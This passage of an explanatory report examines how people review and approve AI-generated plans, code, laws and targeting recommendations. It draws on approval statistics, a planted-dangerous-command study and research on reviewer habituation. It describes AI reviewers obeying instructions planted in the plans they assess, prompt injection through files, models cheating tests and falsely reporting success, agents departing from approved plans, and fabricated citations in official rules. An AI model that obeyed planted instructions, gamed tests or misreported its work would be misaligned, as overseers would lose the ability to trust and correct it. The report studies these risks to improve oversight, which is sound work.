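A staff analyst must also be independent of the drafter. Coding agents normally read and follow a project's instruction file when they start work. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers sometimes obeyed the rules they were supposed to be assessing. A drafter could exploit this by writing in a plan that any AI reviewer should recommend approval. A human analyst who saw that instruction would probably report it. Before relying on an AI analyst, an institution could test it with plans that contain such instructions and see whether it reports or follows them.

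## Records of AI-generated plans and documents approved in practice

Software companies hold records of far more approvals than these experiments produced, by people at work on their own projects.

### Coding plans at Atlassian

In July 2024 the software company Atlassian began offering its engineers HULA, an AI agent for programming tasks. HULA first proposes which files to change and how, and it writes the code only after an engineer approves this plan. Atlassian recorded two months of use:

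| Stage | Number of tasks | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer tried HULA | 663 | – |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| The engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| The engineer sent the code to colleagues for review | 95 | 25% |
| The code became part of the project | 56 | 59% |

Felder and colleagues cite the 82% and say that approval alone does not show how carefully anyone reviewed or understood a plan. One reason so many plans passed may be that engineers could still look at the code and discard it after approving a plan. Most did, and only 13% of the approved plans led to a change in the project.

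In a survey of 109 users, 41% agreed that HULA's planned changes accurately matched the task. This figure isn't directly comparable to the approval rate, which is a share of plans rather than people. Still, some engineers probably approved plans they had doubts about, to see what the code would look like. It is also unclear how many plans were refused, because the records don't distinguish engineers who read the plan and rejected it from those who simply stopped at that stage.

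### Commands and plans in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks users to approve both whole plans and single commands, such as deleting a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans but only 3% of the commands. Users may give plans more thought, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users may reject one only to ask for a revision.

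The 97% approval rate for commands is not enough to establish that many users click without reading, although Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If 50 of 10,000 requested commands were dangerous, a reviewer who made no mistakes would approve 99.5% of the requests. A reviewer who refused 300 at random without reading any would have a lower approval rate, 97%, but would stop only one or two of the dangerous commands on average.

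The 97% also covers only the requests that users still receive. About half of the active users of the command-line version had set rules that let some commands run without a request. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all requests switched off.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a separate Anthropic study, which found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users grant more autonomy. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, though The Decoder describes the increase as small. People who approve fewer steps may therefore still be supervising the agent by stepping in when something looks wrong.

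#### Planted commands

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action, blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

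Adding a person to the automated check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers refused just 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. They would have refused about 16 if their refusals had been independent of auto mode's, so the testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so deleting a file would not have harmed them. Developers protecting their own work might do better, although real dangers are often less obvious than the planted ones. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, but did not report how often auto mode blocked safe commands in this test.

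The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constantly asking people for approval does not keep them safe, but notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He worries more about prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In an outside test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But even without auto mode or other added safeguards, fewer than one in a thousand succeeded against those models, so the test shows little about what the automated check adds.

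Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's records of real sessions. Among sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. The share for auto mode would also look lower if the safety system flagged more harmless sessions in that mode.

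Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That may be sensible if these reviews are rare enough for people to take each one seriously, since the testers did best early in a session. But even early on, they refused only about one dangerous command in six.

### Approvals rise with experience

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined whether people become less careful as they review more AI-written code. Over about seven months in 2025, they followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes that coding agents proposed to public projects. The reviewers approved the change in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of the reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

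In January 2025, the approval rate for AI-written changes was about seven percentage points lower than for human-written changes in the same projects. By June, it was about ten points higher. Reviewers becoming more lenient toward all changes would not fully explain this reversal.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because someone who had merely learned to trust the agents would inspect the code as closely as before. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to write, however carefully they read. The number of comments did not fall among reviewers whose approval rates barely changed, which is what one would expect if people mostly comment when they object.

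Approvals also rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the date, which is evidence that the rise was not just due to better agents. The effects of experience and date are hard to separate, because each person's later reviews also took place later in the year, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer. Experience might also improve the code itself, if people learn which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them.

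Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality, and that the agents received updates during 2025. A software team could record what share of approved changes later needed repair. If that share stayed level while approvals rose, the reviewers were probably right to approve more. Yu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers their own approval rates beside such figures, and having someone else inspect the work after a long run of approvals.

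### Plans and tests as stand-ins for the work

Approval records leave out how people reach their decisions. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers planned with the agent beforehand and reviewed the results afterwards, but few watched it work. The developers used several shortcuts to make the review manageable.

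Some people treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent then did. One checked the plan and the result and said of the rest, "I don't care what it does in between." This is risky because an agent may not follow the plan that was approved. Felder and colleagues cite a study of 16,991 agent runs, which found that agents often departed from their plans and that a poor plan led to worse results than no plan at all.

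Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the designers wanted. Reviewers would then judge the tests instead of the code, which helps only if the tests are complete and easier to judge than the code. In the Waypoint trial, one unfinished program passed all its tests.

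The developers relied on the agent most for work they knew little about. One said of details in an unfamiliar software library, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Such agreement is weaker evidence if both were trained on much the same data.

The same group was sometimes very careful with other work. One developer read every line of code that would go into a larger system, because colleagues relied on that developer to know what it did. Others let agents work almost unsupervised on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts necessary adaptations, since nobody can check everything an agent produces. That is a fair defence of selective checking, but the interviews do not show how many faults the shortcuts let through.

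### Public documents drafted with AI

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, unanimously passed a law that stops the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. Jeantet and Savarese report in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (2023) that councillor Ramiro Rosário had asked ChatGPT to write it. He presented the text without changing it or telling his colleagues where it came from. His request was 289 characters long, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024).

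Several committees examined the text before the vote, and the mayor approved it afterwards. Any of these steps could have stopped the law, so the council was not necessarily rubber-stamping it. Its members could also judge such a narrow proposal on its merits, whoever had written it. But Silicon UK's *Brazilian City Passes Law Drafted By ChatGPT* reports that Rosário did not reveal the text's origin until six days after the law took effect, so members had no reason to check for mistakes typical of AI systems, such as invented sources. That check could have mattered for a longer document.

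Vohnoutka (2026), in *Community Health Grants Spared For Now*, reports that a federal judge halted new US Department of Health and Human Services rules that cut tens of millions of dollars from local grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. The judge found that the department had relied on nonexistent studies that an AI system had apparently invented. The department also misinterpreted real studies, according to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026).

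Checking whether a study exists takes a few minutes and no medical knowledge. The invented studies suggest that nobody made this basic check, not that the subject was too hard for the officials who approved the rules. A misread study is harder to catch, because somebody has to read it and compare it with what the document claims. The problem came out in court, after the department had issued the rules.

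The US Congress has staff who can catch such errors before a vote. But Moon (2026), citing Politico, reports in *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* that AI-generated bills full of mistakes have overwhelmed the drafters in the House's Office of Legislative Counsel. AI has reduced the work of writing a bill more than the work of checking one, and staff who spend their time repairing these drafts have less of it for other bills.

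*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or semi-official documents unnoticed. Lists like this cannot show how common the problem is. They also over-represent invented citations, which are easier to prove than weak arguments once somebody looks.

### AI-assisted targeting

Military commanders also approve AI-assisted recommendations, often under much greater time pressure. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a system made by Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours at the start of the war on Iran in February 2026. One person approving every target would have had less than 90 seconds for each, though several people working at once would have had longer.

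One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. An approval can be unsound even when a human makes the final decision. If the intelligence was out of date, the approver needed recent information about the site rather than a closer reading of the recommendation.

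### Machine-checked proof

Mathematicians can have very good reason to trust and approve some AI work they don't understand. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. The release included a version for Lean, a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Someone who cannot follow that construction can still rely on Lean to reject a faulty step.

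People must still judge whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of a limited number of values. Each rule links two variables, so that the value of one determines what the other must be. Roughly, the conjecture is that it is extremely hard to tell puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which almost none can.

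The number of possible values must be able to grow as "almost none" becomes stricter. With only ten values, some solution always satisfies at least a tenth of the rules, so no puzzle limits every solution to 1%. A formal statement that fixed the number of values first would therefore be a different claim, and Lean would check a proof of it just as strictly without indicating that it was the wrong one.

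This arrangement works because people have far less to check when the statement is much shorter than the proof. Most institutional plans have no such statement. Nobody can write down in formal logic everything that would make a merger good for shareholders. A computer can check parts of a plan, such as whether a budget adds up or whether an agent makes a backup before every deletion. But a backup on the same disk would pass the backup check and might not protect any data.

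### Errors that people may not notice

Bowkis and colleagues call tasks with a clear test of success, such as proving a theorem, "crisp" and all others "fuzzy". In May 2026 they argued that some fuzzy tasks are especially hard to supervise because people make systematic errors in judging the results. In AI safety research, for example, nobody can safely release a powerful system to see whether it causes harm, so researchers have to decide how much a set of indirect tests proves.

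AI agents may make mistakes that a person would not. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", from which the AI system being tested could work out what the researchers are looking for. A reviewer used to human mistakes might not think to check the file name. Agents can also produce more research than people can examine, which makes it harder to notice that many studies share an assumption. Later, they may also use arguments that nobody can follow.

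In many sciences, further experiments eventually expose such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety researchers cannot count on later experiments in this way, because a mistaken approval could release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

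Bowkis and colleagues base part of their case on how AI models already behave. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They accept that people can still catch many current errors fairly easily, but predict that later errors will be harder to spot. Testing this prediction would require giving the same reviewers human and AI research with known faults and counting the faults they miss.

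The invented health studies support only part of this argument. An official is unlikely to cite a non-existent study by accident, so the error was not a typical human one. But anyone who looked for the studies could have caught the error. At least in public documents, some of the damage so far has happened because nobody made easy checks.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring and lending. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when something goes wrong, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

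Most ordinary coding plans fall outside the high-risk category. Where the rules do apply, Dhanorkar and colleagues expect them to conflict with the shortcuts developers use to save time. Article 14 covers what reviewers must be able to do but sets no minimum share of faults they must catch.

Some AI companies have adopted their own rules. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Staff use can reveal problems that research tests missed, so the later review can draw on better evidence. But unless outsiders take part, the company both makes the case and decides whether to accept it.

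Outside auditors could help decision-makers who cannot fully understand the documents they approve. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors may start before they know which standards to apply. The companies will also hire their own auditors, as Enron did, which could weaken the auditors' independence.

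#### Whether oversight rules can do harm

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these policies can make matters worse. They assume that people can recognise an algorithm's mistakes, but research suggests that people often cannot. A government can then defend a flawed system by pointing to the official who reviews its output, and blame that official when the system fails.

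A weak check is better than none if the institution would have used the same system anyway. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, all of which would have gone through without a check. But this argument fails if the institution adopts the system only because it was promised human review, much as Enron's directors accepted Fastow's conflict of interest because there were controls on it.

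Green would instead require government agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that people can provide the oversight the agencies promise. An agency could do this by testing its reviewers with planted errors, as Anthropic did, and with recommendations known to be sound.
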